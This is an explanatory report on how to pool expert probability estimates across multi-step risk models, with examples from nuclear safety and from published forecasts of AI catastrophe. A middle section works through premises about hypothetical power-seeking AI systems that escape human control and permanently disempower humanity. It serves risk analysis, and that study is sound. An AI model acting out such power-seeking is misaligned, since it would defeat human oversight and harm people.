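In the example, the first term is 0.09. The second is zero if the computer draws each expert's values independently, and about 0.015 if the values are fully linked. The second term is relatively small here because the experts disagree sharply, but it could be the larger one on a panel whose members agree closely and are all very unsure.

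The third reason is an unknown that affects every expert's estimates at once. Suppose both experts think there is a 50% chance that criminals already have a certain hacking tool. If criminals have it, expert 1 would give each step a probability of 0.9 and expert 2 would give each 0.3. If they don't, the figures are 0.7 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.2, so an analyst who asks only for averages gets the same inputs as before. If the simulation decides once per run whether criminals have the tool, the pooled probability rises from 0.26 to 0.275 with one expert per run, and from 0.125 to 0.14 with an expert drawn separately at each step.

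The analyst has to add the tool to the model as a node and ask each expert for estimates with and without it, because choosing experts differently cannot account for it. Murray and colleagues do something like this for AI capability by having all their experts estimate each step for the same benchmark scores. Other shared unknowns remain outside the model. For example, if every expert relies on an incident database that omits attacks the victims never reported, all their ranges may be too low, and no sampling scheme will reveal the error.

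### Shared failure data in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers deal with linked uncertainty routinely, because plants contain many copies of the same equipment. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps of the same model and loses cooling only if both fail. Engineers estimate the failure probability, q, from a single set of records. Even if the pumps break down independently, an error in q affects both of them. The mean probability that both fail is

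mean of q² = (mean of q)² + variance of q

This is the covariance identity again, with possible values of q in place of experts. Multiplying the two pumps' mean probabilities gives only the first term. George Apostolakis and Stanley Kaplan drew attention to this error in 1981, and engineers now call the dependence between the pumps' probabilities the state-of-knowledge correlation. A simulation avoids the error by drawing q once per run and using it for every pump of that model. Choi (2018) explains in *An Analytical SOKC Solver for Log-normal Distribution* that inputs estimated from a common data source are fully correlated.

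Failure probabilities in nuclear studies often follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a normal one. For n identical components that must all fail, the correct mean is larger than the product of the means by a factor of

e^(n(n − 1)σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of q. Engineers often describe the width of the distribution by its range factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median.

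| Range factor | Two components | Three components |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 18 |
| 10 | 7.1 | about 360 |

If each of two pumps has a mean failure probability of 0.01 and a range factor of 5, the probability that both fail is 0.00026, not 0.0001.

The effect on a whole plant depends on how much of its risk comes from such combinations. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008) estimates that for pairs of linked components with a range factor of 3, the correlation changes the total by less than 10% if those pairs account for less than about 18% of the risk. With a range factor of 10, the limit is about 2%. In several plant models that EPRI surveyed, including the correlation raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10%. This is partly because the models already contain separate terms for a common cause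 disabling several components at once, which usually matter more, and partly because plant-specific data divide the equipment into smaller groups with separate estimates. But the correlation can matter a great deal for particular accidents, such as the simultaneous rupture of valves that keep reactor coolant out of connected piping.

US regulators expect analysts to account for the correlation. The 2017 revision of the NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (probabilistic risk assessments), first issued in 2009, warns that ignoring the correlation understates both the mean risk and the uncertainty about it. It can also make the software discard important accident sequences, because the software drops any whose calculated frequency falls below a cutoff.

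The analyst's work depends on which of three levels of detail the study must meet under an American engineering standard. At the lowest level, a single calculated figure is enough if the correlation is unimportant. At the middle level, if the correlation is important, the analyst must carry the distributions for the significant inputs through the model with the correlation included. At the highest level, the analyst must do this for every input. The NRC adds that proving the correlation unimportant is often as much work as including it.

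This practice is a strong precedent for drawing a shared unknown once per run. It is weaker support for drawing one expert per run, because the steps of an attack, unlike identical pumps, do not share one probability. The two cases match if the experts disagree only about a single fact, such as the attackers' skill. Even then, drawing one expert per run doesn't meet the nuclear rule unless the simulation also draws the value of that fact from the expert's distribution only once.

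### Partial links between steps

An analyst can also link the steps partially, a compromise between drawing a new expert at each step and using one expert for the whole run. One way is to use a copula, a mathematical rule for how several quantities vary together that leaves each one's distribution unchanged. With the most common kind, the normal copula, the computer draws three numbers from normal distributions with a chosen correlation, converts each to a percentile, and takes the value at that percentile in the pooled distribution for the matching step. In the running example, a percentile below 50 gives 0.2 and one above 50 gives 0.8.

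| Correlation of the three numbers | Average probability of harm | Chance of exceeding 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 39% |
| 1 | 0.26 | 50% |

A correlation of 0.9 sounds close to complete, but it leaves the chance of exceeding 0.2 well below 50%.

The result depends on the copula as well as the correlation. When the three normal numbers have a correlation of 0.5, the values at any two steps have a correlation of 1/3. Other copulas can produce the same 1/3 for every pair of steps but give an average anywhere from 0.152 to 0.188 and a 17% to 33% chance of exceeding 0.2. This is because pairwise correlations don't determine how often all three steps are high together, which is what a chain depends on most.

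Rank correlation is a simpler way to do nearly the same thing. The computer draws a list of values for each step separately, then reorders the lists so that high values tend to fall in the same runs. The analyst specifies a rank correlation for each pair of steps, and these correlations must be compatible. For example, the ranks at steps 2 and 3 cannot be strongly opposed if both closely follow the ranks at step 1.

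Both methods need correlations between steps, which panels are rarely large enough to estimate well. A model with three steps needs three correlations, one for each pair of steps, and a model with ten steps needs 45. If a panel has only two experts and they disagree about both steps in a pair, the observed correlation is always exactly 1 or −1, so it provides no evidence about the right value. Even with nine experts, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.25 to 0.87.

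A larger panel would give a better measure of how opinions about different steps vary together, but the analyst can learn only from the experts' reasons whether an expert who is right about one step is more likely to be right about the next. To learn how one expert's uncertainties are linked, the analyst can ask what the expert would estimate for step 2 if the true figure for step 1 were at the top of the expert's range.

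If the analyst knows what links the steps, Murray and colleagues suggest giving them a common parent, a node such as attacker skill that influences them all. They suggest keeping copulas for links with no identifiable cause. With two levels of skill, each expert must give six figures for the three steps instead of three, plus a probability that the attackers are skilled. This is more work, but people can argue about attacker skill and look for evidence on it, which is hard to do with a correlation of 0.5.

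### Experts who answer only some of the steps

When each specialist has covered only part of the model, the analyst can use block sampling, which means dividing the steps into blocks, each covered by its own group of experts, and drawing one expert for each block in every run. Livermore applied the same principle when it paired earthquake experts. EPRI similarly describes grouping linked failures and treating each group as a unit.

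Suppose experts 1 and 2 cover only steps 1 and 2, while experts 3 and 4 cover step 3 and give it 0.8 and 0.2. The first pair's results for their two steps are 0.64 and 0.04. Multiplying these by the step 3 values gives 0.512, 0.128, 0.032 and 0.008, each in a quarter of the runs. The average is 0.17 and the chance of exceeding 0.2 is 25%. Both match the results from the normal copula at a correlation of 0.5, but the analyst did not have to estimate a correlation.

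In block sampling, the analyst instead assumes no link between the blocks. If experts 1 and 3 both give high figures because they think the attackers are skilled, the average of 0.17 is too low. The analyst cannot detect such a link from the data if nobody has answered questions in both blocks, so it helps to have at least a few people estimate steps in both. The analyst can then check whether those who give high figures in one block also do so in the other, and ask them why. Asking everyone about attacker skill can also connect the blocks.

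A missing answer inside a block is harder to handle. If expert 2 skips step 2, the analyst can leave expert 2 out of that block, but this discards a usable answer for step 1. The analyst can instead fill the gap with a randomly chosen colleague's figure, which keeps the step 1 answer but breaks the link that block sampling was meant to preserve. On a larger panel, the figure can come from colleagues whose other answers are close to expert 2's. In the running example, the only colleague is expert 1, whose figure would give expert 2 a probability of 0.16 for steps 1 and 2 together instead of 0.04. With so few experts, it is better to ask expert 2 for the missing answer.

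## How forecasts of AI catastrophe in several premises were combined

Several well-known forecasts of AI catastrophe are chains of conditional probabilities, and a few include every participant's answers. An analyst can pool those answers before multiplying the probabilities, then after, and compare the results. The forecasts were made from 2021 to 2023, before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed.

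### Six premises from one author

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He estimated the chance that AI systems beyond human control will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. His argument has six premises, and he gave each a probability on the condition that the earlier ones are true:

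1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what power over people would bring them (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
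5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The probability of catastrophe is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

He called this about 5%, and would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes from power-seeking AI that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises.

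A single forecaster has no judgments to pool but faces some of the same difficulties. When Carlsmith used low and then high estimates for every premise, the combined probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Sampling from distributions over the premises narrowed the range a little, but he noted that this also missed some correlations. He also worried that people struggle to imagine the earlier premises being true, and so underestimate how closely the later ones are connected to them. And if people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, each extra premise lowers the combined probability. Critics call this the multiple stage fallacy.

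As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is 4.6%, close to the original. The check is weak because he was already used to the six premises and tried to keep his numbers consistent across versions.

### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the draft and answer the same questions, using a form titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Because the claims were imprecise, reviewers needed to give only a loose sense of how they saw each one. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists twelve reviewers' answers side by side without pooling them. Nine reviewers gave a number for all six premises. All figures in the table are percentages, and the product column was calculated for this report from each reviewer's answers.

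| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Reviewer's own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.41 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 43.5 | 65 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11.4 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30.0 | 30 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9.0 | 9 |
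| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Average | 61.9 | 67.2 | 52.2 | 57.6 | 53.3 | 83.8 | 11.2 | 13.6 |

Node-first linear pooling multiplies the six averages:

0.619 × 0.672 × 0.522 × 0.576 × 0.533 × 0.838 = 0.056

Output linear pooling averages the nine products, which gives 0.112. Averaging after multiplication rather than before it therefore doubles the estimated probability of catastrophe, about the same ratio as in the three-step chain (0.26 against 0.125).

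For the logarithmic pool, averaging the log-odds at each premise gives

0.638 × 0.704 × 0.391 × 0.596 × 0.488 × 0.904 = 0.046

At the output, the nine products have average log-odds of −4.29, which corresponds to a probability of 0.013. The four procedures, again by new calculation, give:

| Panel | Node-first, linear | Node-first, logarithmic | Output, linear | Output, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
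| Nine reviewers | 5.6% | 4.6% | 11.2% | 1.3% |
| The same without Thorstad | 7.8% | 10.1% | 12.6% | 5.2% |

The highest total is more than eight times the lowest. Thorstad's answers explain much of the spread. He put the third premise at one in a thousand, and his total is so small that adding him to the panel cuts the logarithmic pool at the output by three-quarters. Adding him barely changes the linear output pool, because Kokotajlo and Lifland together supply 73% of it.

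The linear gap comes from reviewers who gave high or low probabilities across several premises, and their comments suggest why. Kokotajlo expected advanced AI soon and thought that much of the optimism about later premises depended on warning shots, smaller failures that alert people in time. Someone who doubts that warning shots will come, or that people will respond to them, should give high probabilities to both premises 4 and 5. The anonymous engineer trusted warning shots to prevent large failures, and so gave premise 4 a probability of 10%, but gave premise 5 a probability of 90%. The two figures are consistent if disaster is hard to stop in a world where people have ignored the warnings. Node-first pooling would combine that 90% with other reviewers' much higher figures for premise 4.

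The other three reviewers show how node-first pooling can reduce the number of experts included. Wallace skipped the sixth premise, and an anonymous computer scientist gave several answers only as upper or lower bounds. Soares rearranged the argument, giving 85% to the first premise, 95% to a version of the third that depended only on the first, and 95% to catastrophe given both. His answers don't fit node-first pooling over six premises, but an analyst can add their product, 77%, to the nine other forecasts at the output, which raises the linear pool from 11.2% to 17.7%.

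Soares's estimates fit a version with three premises. Merging premises 2 and 3 into one premise and 4 to 6 into another raises the nine reviewers' node-first linear total from 5.6% to 6.9%, and adding Soares raises it to 10.0%. The comparison is rough because his 95% for the second of the three premises did not separately require strong incentives, as the others' products for premises 2 and 3 did. Still, leaving him out because of the form of his answer clearly changed the result more than merging the premises did.

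The reviewers' totals didn't have to be the product of their premise probabilities. Kokotajlo, who had raised the multiple stage fallacy as an objection, gave a total of 65%, well above his product of 43.5%. An analyst who wants each reviewer's considered view of the conclusion would average the totals, which gives 13.6% for all nine.

### Superforecasters on the same premises

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the company Good Judgment to have superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, review the report and forecast its premises. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them described as AI experts, first answered alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge one another and other superforecasters could join in. Everyone could update their forecasts one last time in May 2023.

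Good Judgment took the median forecast for each premise and, separately, the median of the overall probabilities. The products in the table are new calculations for the first round. For the final round, multiplying the premise medians gives roughly 0.2%, matching the figure that appeared alongside the published results.

| Premise | Median, first round | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are feasible | 67.5% | 80% |
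| 2. Strong incentives | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median of overall answers | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The product of the premises' medians is about three times the median overall answer in the first round and a fifth of it in the final round. The product of medians need not equal the median of the individual products. In the first round, eleven of the twenty people who answered every premise gave at least one of them 5% or less, but they chose different premises, so no premise has a median below 13.5%. Multiplying the medians therefore gives the forecast of someone with no strong doubt about any premise, unlike most of the panel. The median of the twenty individual products is only 0.14%.

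The reversal in May 2023 is harder to explain because only the medians are public for that round. Participants may have given direct answers higher than the products of their own premise probabilities, perhaps because they counted routes to catastrophe outside the premises. Or the medians may have combined differently after the discussion. Neither order of averaging can be recalculated for the final panel without the individual answers.

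For the first round, the published answers of those twenty people allow the linear calculation. Node-first pooling gives

0.609 × 0.794 × 0.513 × 0.328 × 0.181 × 0.606 = 0.009

and the average of the twenty products is 0.015. The ratio of 1.7 is a little smaller than for the reviewers, but the higher figure rests on even fewer people. One forecaster's product is 16%, another's is 7.8%, and together they supply four-fifths of the output pool.

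The logarithmic pool fails on this panel. One forecaster gave disempowerment a probability of 0.0%, perhaps after rounding, which makes the pooled probability of catastrophe zero in both orders. Without this forecaster, output pooling gives about 0.05%. Node-first pooling still fails, because premises 2, 3, 4 and 6 each have an answer of exactly 100% from at least one of the remaining forecasters, so the formula treats all four as certain. An analyst could replace 0% and 100% with slightly less extreme numbers, but the result would depend heavily on the numbers chosen.

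Most forecasters appear to have reached their overall answer by multiplying their premises. Of the eighteen people who gave both six premises and a numerical total, thirteen gave a total close to the product. In two important exceptions, one forecaster's premises multiply to 0.4% but the overall answer is 15%, and another's multiply to 0.007% but the overall answer is 5%. Both may have ignored the conditions on the later premises or had other routes to catastrophe in mind. The eighteen overall answers average 2.6%, while the same people's products average 1.6%. Good Judgment was right to ask participants whether their product differed from the figure they would have given directly, because the answer helps determine which figure to use.

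One row of the data is a small example of node-first pooling within a single person. This forecaster answered every question twice, once for each of two definitions of strategic awareness, and the published sheet averages the two answers to each question. The averaged premise probabilities multiply to 0.005%, while the averaged overall answer is 0.1%, about twenty times higher. The two sets of answers evidently differed at several premises at once, and averaging each premise separately mixed them.

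The superforecasters ended higher than Carlsmith on the first three premises and much lower on the last three. Their final overall estimate of 1% changed his view only a little, although he became somewhat less confident in it. He found few of the written arguments persuasive, and he regarded the sixth premise as partly a matter of ethics, on which a forecasting record carries less weight. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% on that premise with his 95% would raise the product of their final medians from 0.2% to 0.5%.

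The superforecasters also answered three questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and one about losing control of it. Their final medians were 40% for AGI by 2070 and 6% for the chance that loss of control would then cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%. This estimate covers 130 more years than the 1% and uses a different definition of the technology, so the two figures need not conflict.

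### Synthetic forecasts and the 1.6% headline

In 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes for essays that would change its estimates of AI risk. One entry was *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which Bates, a health economist, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Froolow. Bates put the probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, while the fund had given 15% for catastrophe if AGI is invented.

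He surveyed 42 people in online communities interested in AI risk, of whom 14 described themselves as experts to some degree. The questions followed the six-premise model with two changes. They started from the assumption that someone had invented AGI, and they included the probability that nobody would deliberately give it a catastrophic task. The averages were:

| Premise, given the ones above | All respondents | Self-described experts |
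|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Alignment initially much harder | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately sets a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| High-impact inputs let AGI do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
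| Average of direct answers | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Multiplying the average answers for the six premises is node-first linear pooling. The other three procedures need more than the averages. An output pool needs each person's six answers, and the logarithmic pool needs at least the full list of answers for each premise. In both groups, the direct answers are higher than the products. This could be because people who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too, but it is equally consistent with respondents counting catastrophes that the six premises leave out.

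Bates considered both 18.7% and 23.2% misleading because they reduce an uncertain quantity to one number. Using a method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, he gave each premise a distribution based on the survey and multiplied draws from these distributions to produce a large set of synthetic forecasts. Most of these forecasts are small because a low value for any one premise makes the product low. About a third are below 1%, more than half are below 3%, and 7.6% are above 35%.

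The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds of these forecasts, converted back into a probability. Their arithmetic mean is 9.65%. The geometric mean accounts for a factor of six in the fall from the survey's 18.7%, and something else accounts for a factor of two. If the draws had come independently from the raw answers, the arithmetic mean would have stayed at 18.7%, as it does for any sampling that picks a fresh expert at each step. The way he built the distributions therefore seems to have lowered the average too, apart from the choice of mean at the end. (Before converting answers to odds he changed 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%, but this alters the averages very little.)

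A reader who worked for the FTX Foundation objected to the geometric mean with a bet. Suppose you think your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and you consider the two equally likely. A bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose is then worth

0.25 × 80 − 0.75 × 20 = $5

because your overall chance of winning is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, and on that figure the bet loses $11 on average. Someone who used it would turn down a good bet. The argument is sound if the spread represents one person's uncertainty about the world, which is how Bates presents his result when he writes of the chance that we live in a low-risk world. If the spread represents disagreement among forecasters, the geometric mean is one of several defensible ways to combine them, and whether it forecasts better is a question for evidence. He replied that he preferred it only weakly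 and that no single summary could replace the distribution.

The same reader also doubted the distribution. A 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball can be described as an even chance of a 9.9% risk and a 10.1% risk, or as an even chance of a 1% risk and a 19% risk. Both average 10%, but they imply very different chances that we live in a low-risk world. The split is informative only if it reflects a real fact that the decision-maker cannot change, such as how hard alignment is, and disagreement between survey respondents may not reflect any such fact.

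Synthetic forecasts also lose any within-expert correlation if the draws at different premises are independent, and the nine reviewers show the effect. Thorstad gave extremely low answers to premises 3 and 5, so one of the nine actual forecasts contains an extreme answer. With a fresh reviewer at each premise, the share of synthetic forecasts that contain at least one of these two answers is

1 − (8/9)² = 21%

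and every one of them comes out below 0.5%. Sampling has spread one person's skepticism over about twice as many forecasts. It has done something similar to high forecasts, since no single draw can produce Kokotajlo's 43.5% unless nearly all the other draws are high as well.

This objection affects the arithmetic mean and the shares below 1% or 3% more than it affects the headline figure of 1.6%. Mixing respondents does not change a geometric mean of products, although converting to odds introduces a small shift that grows when some totals are large. The objection about bets is therefore the main one against the 1.6% figure, while the objection about correlation applies to the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world.

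Other readers argued that the estimate treats the six-premise structure as certain. They said that a catastrophe could also happen in ways the premises exclude, and that averaging over several structures would probably raise the total. Bates agreed that the structure mattered but thought a different one could also lower the risk of this particular catastrophe. In a follow-up essay, alignment could arrive before or after the dangerous systems, and the estimated risk fell by about a third. Bates has not replaced the 1.6%. He did revise the original essay to specify a geometric mean of odds, because readers had taken it for a geometric mean of probabilities, under which the probabilities of an event and its opposite may not add up to one.

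### Forecasts of the conclusion alone

Some groups forecast catastrophe directly, without breaking it into premises. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group, published its members' aggregated answers to five questions about AI, including a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe. In an earlier discussion of the six-premise report, almost all the members had seemed to give at least 5% to disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070, and many had given at least 10%.

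The 25% forecast answers one question about the conclusion, so there are no premises to pool first and the order of pooling does not matter. The figure can still depend on the rule used to combine the members' forecasts. A reader noted that forecasts on the public site Metaculus implied 2% to 2.5%, about a tenth as much. That difference between groups is far larger than the twofold gap between the two orders of linear pooling in the reviewers' answers. Someone worried about a forecast should therefore ask who took part before asking how the analyst averaged their answers.

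*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that Samotsvety later put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31%, and compares this with superforecasters' answers, which imply about a 1% chance of advanced AI by the same year. Samotsvety's 31% is a forecast of when AGI will arrive and does not revise the takeover figure.

The superforecasters' low numbers came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks directly between June and October 2022, in four stages of individual work and discussion. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and one participant has said there was barely any argument in their subgroup.

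## Which ways of pooling have forecast better

Nobody can yet score the forecasts of AI catastrophe, because their deadlines are decades away, so evidence on which pooling rule predicts better has to come from questions with known answers. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both.

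The choice of score can favor one pooling rule over another. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* pairs the linear pool with the quadratic score (a version of the Brier score) and the logarithmic pool with the log score. The two scores differ most on rare events. If an event happens, forecasts of 0.01 and 0.001 get similar Brier scores (0.980 and 0.998) but log scores of 4.6 and 6.9.

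### Calibrated experts and their average

Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) that a weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated because its probabilities are too close to the middle.

Suppose two calibrated experts have separate evidence about events that happen half the time, and each always answers 0.8 or 0.2. When both experts answer 0.8, Dawid and colleagues' formula gives 0.94, but both pools give 0.8.

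When experts are calibrated, their linear pool is underconfident because their disagreements cancel in the average. The variance of a calibrated expert's forecasts equals their covariance with the outcomes. Averaging preserves the experts' mean covariance with the outcomes but reduces the variance by the mean squared distance between the experts' forecasts and their average. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) likewise finds that the pool's underconfidence is proportional to the experts' expected disagreement.

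Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to adjust the average using a curve fitted to past outcomes. However, experts are often overconfident, and averaging can then help. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, cites 2004 work by Hora showing that a linear pool of overconfident forecasters may be better calibrated than its members.

### Pushing the average away from one half

A simpler correction is extremizing, which raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one:

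extremized odds = (pooled odds)^a

A factor of a = 2 turns 0.8 into 0.94, which is the right probability for the two experts with separate evidence. If they had both relied on the same evidence, 0.8 would have been right and 0.94 too high.

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why averages of real forecasts might need to be moved closer to 0 or 1. First, the probability scale is bounded. If the best available probability is 0.99, a forecaster can be at most 0.01 too high but could be far too low, so errors pull the mean toward the middle. The median is largely unaffected. Second, forecasters who know they are missing information keep their forecasts closer to 0.5, although the group as a whole has more information than any one of them. This affects both the mean and the median.

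Baron and colleagues used data from the first year of a forecasting tournament on international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The tournament had 1,973 forecasters and 102 questions. For 80 questions with two possible answers, they found the factor that gave the best Brier score, separately for forecasters who rated their own expertise on the question high and for those who rated it low.

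| Self-rated expertise | Average | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| High | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Low | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Low | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The median is more accurate than the mean before extremizing but less accurate afterwards. The gains from extremizing are probably overstated, because the factors were chosen and scored on the same questions. Baron and colleagues also excluded one question as misleading. Its mean forecast was on the wrong side of one half, so extremizing would have made that forecast worse.

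They report that extremizing each person's forecast before averaging did worse than extremizing the average, partly because it also makes forecasts on the wrong side of 50% more extreme. Averaging log-odds and then extremizing seemed to do slightly better than either. Satopää, Baron and colleagues developed that method in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014). They tested it on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it beat several widely used pooling rules.

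It is less clear how far to extremize a pooled forecast. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves, under its model of how forecasters share information, that extremizing slightly is more likely to improve the forecast than to worsen it, but that extremizing is not guaranteed to help.

### Means, medians and odds on Metaculus

*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) compared pooling rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Sevilla scored each rule twice, once weighting all forecasters equally and once giving more weight to recent forecasts.

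| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights | Brier, recent favored | Log, recent favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.439 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.418 | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.410 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| The same, pushed away from 50% | 0.126 | 0.391 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| The same, pushed away from 36% | 0.120 | 0.377 | 0.106 | 0.340 |

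The geometric mean of odds, which is the logarithmic pool for a single event, scores better than the mean in every column. But favoring recent forecasts improves the mean's Brier score by 0.016, twice as much as switching to the geometric mean of odds does.

The best factor for pushing the pooled forecast away from 50% was about 1.5, well below the tournament's. The last row uses a factor derived by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, which approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of forecasters grows. This factor performs best in the worst case if each extra forecaster adds less new information than the one before. The last row also pushes forecasts away from the share of questions that resolved "yes" instead of from 50%, though Sevilla admits that this share is known only in hindsight. Neyman told him that the factor should ultimately come from data.

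Language models have given mixed results. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined ten forecasts for each of 1,610 questions and found almost no difference between the mean (0.1140) and the median (0.1138), although recalibrating the combined forecast helped. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a fixed factor of √3 worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542 and increased the mismatch between forecasts of an event and of its opposite by 61%.

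*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports the reverse of the Metaculus ranking. On questions screened so that the models could not have learned the answers in training, the mean scored 0.313, the median 0.343 and the geometric mean of odds (the logarithmic pool) 0.360, where lower is better. All three did worse than always answering 0.5, and the mean picked the right side only 51% of the time. When forecasters have so little information, forecasts near 0.5 score best, and the mean tends to stay near 0.5. The logarithmic pool's success on Metaculus therefore depends on having informed forecasters.

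### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

For a quantity such as attacks per year, the linear pool averages the experts' probabilities for each range of values. An analyst can instead average the experts' medians, their 95th percentiles, and every other quantile. Suppose one expert expects 40 attacks a year and the other 60, and each gives a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5.

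| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 50 | 11.2 | 25% |
| Average the quantiles | 50 | 5 | 2.3% |

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) finds that linear pooling tends to increase spread, as it does here. The extra spread is a fault if the experts were already calibrated. *A Kernel Score Perspective* shows that quantile averaging is then better calibrated under certain conditions, including that the experts' forecasts sometimes fall on opposite sides of the truth. It also shows that quantile averaging, like linear pooling, does not preserve calibration. If the experts were overconfident, the linear pool's extra spread is a useful correction, whereas quantile averaging keeps their narrow ranges.

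The two methods always give the same mean, so choosing between them does not change the gap between pooling before and after propagation in the three-step chain. But the choice matters to a regulator who cares about the chance of exceeding a ceiling.

### Weighting experts by their record

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the best-known method of performance weighting, the classical model. Experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the quantities of interest and for seed questions whose answers the study's analyst knows. On 20 seed questions, a calibrated expert should have about one true value below the 5th percentile, nine in each of the two middle ranges, and one above the 95th. The analyst weights each expert by the product of two scores, one for how plausible the expert's actual pattern would be if the expert were calibrated and one for how narrow the expert's ranges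 are. The analyst can also give poorly calibrated experts no weight.

Performance weights usually beat equal weights on the seed questions used to set them, but this is weak evidence that they forecast better. A fairer test is to set the weights on some seed questions and score the pool on the others. In such tests on the studies that Cooke and his colleagues have collected, performance weighting still tends to give more informative distributions than equal weighting, but with somewhat worse calibration.

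Performance weights can be used to pool judgments either before or after propagation. Seed questions on each topic could provide separate weights for each step of the model, and one overall score per expert would be enough for pooling outputs. The tests score each quantity separately, so they do not compare these two uses.

### Why these results do not settle the order

The order of pooling makes no difference on a single question. In a chain, both orders still give the same pooled probability for step 1. They differ only at step 2, where the linear output pool shifts weight toward the expert who thought step 1 more likely. A rule's score on separate events therefore doesn't show whether that shift is justified.

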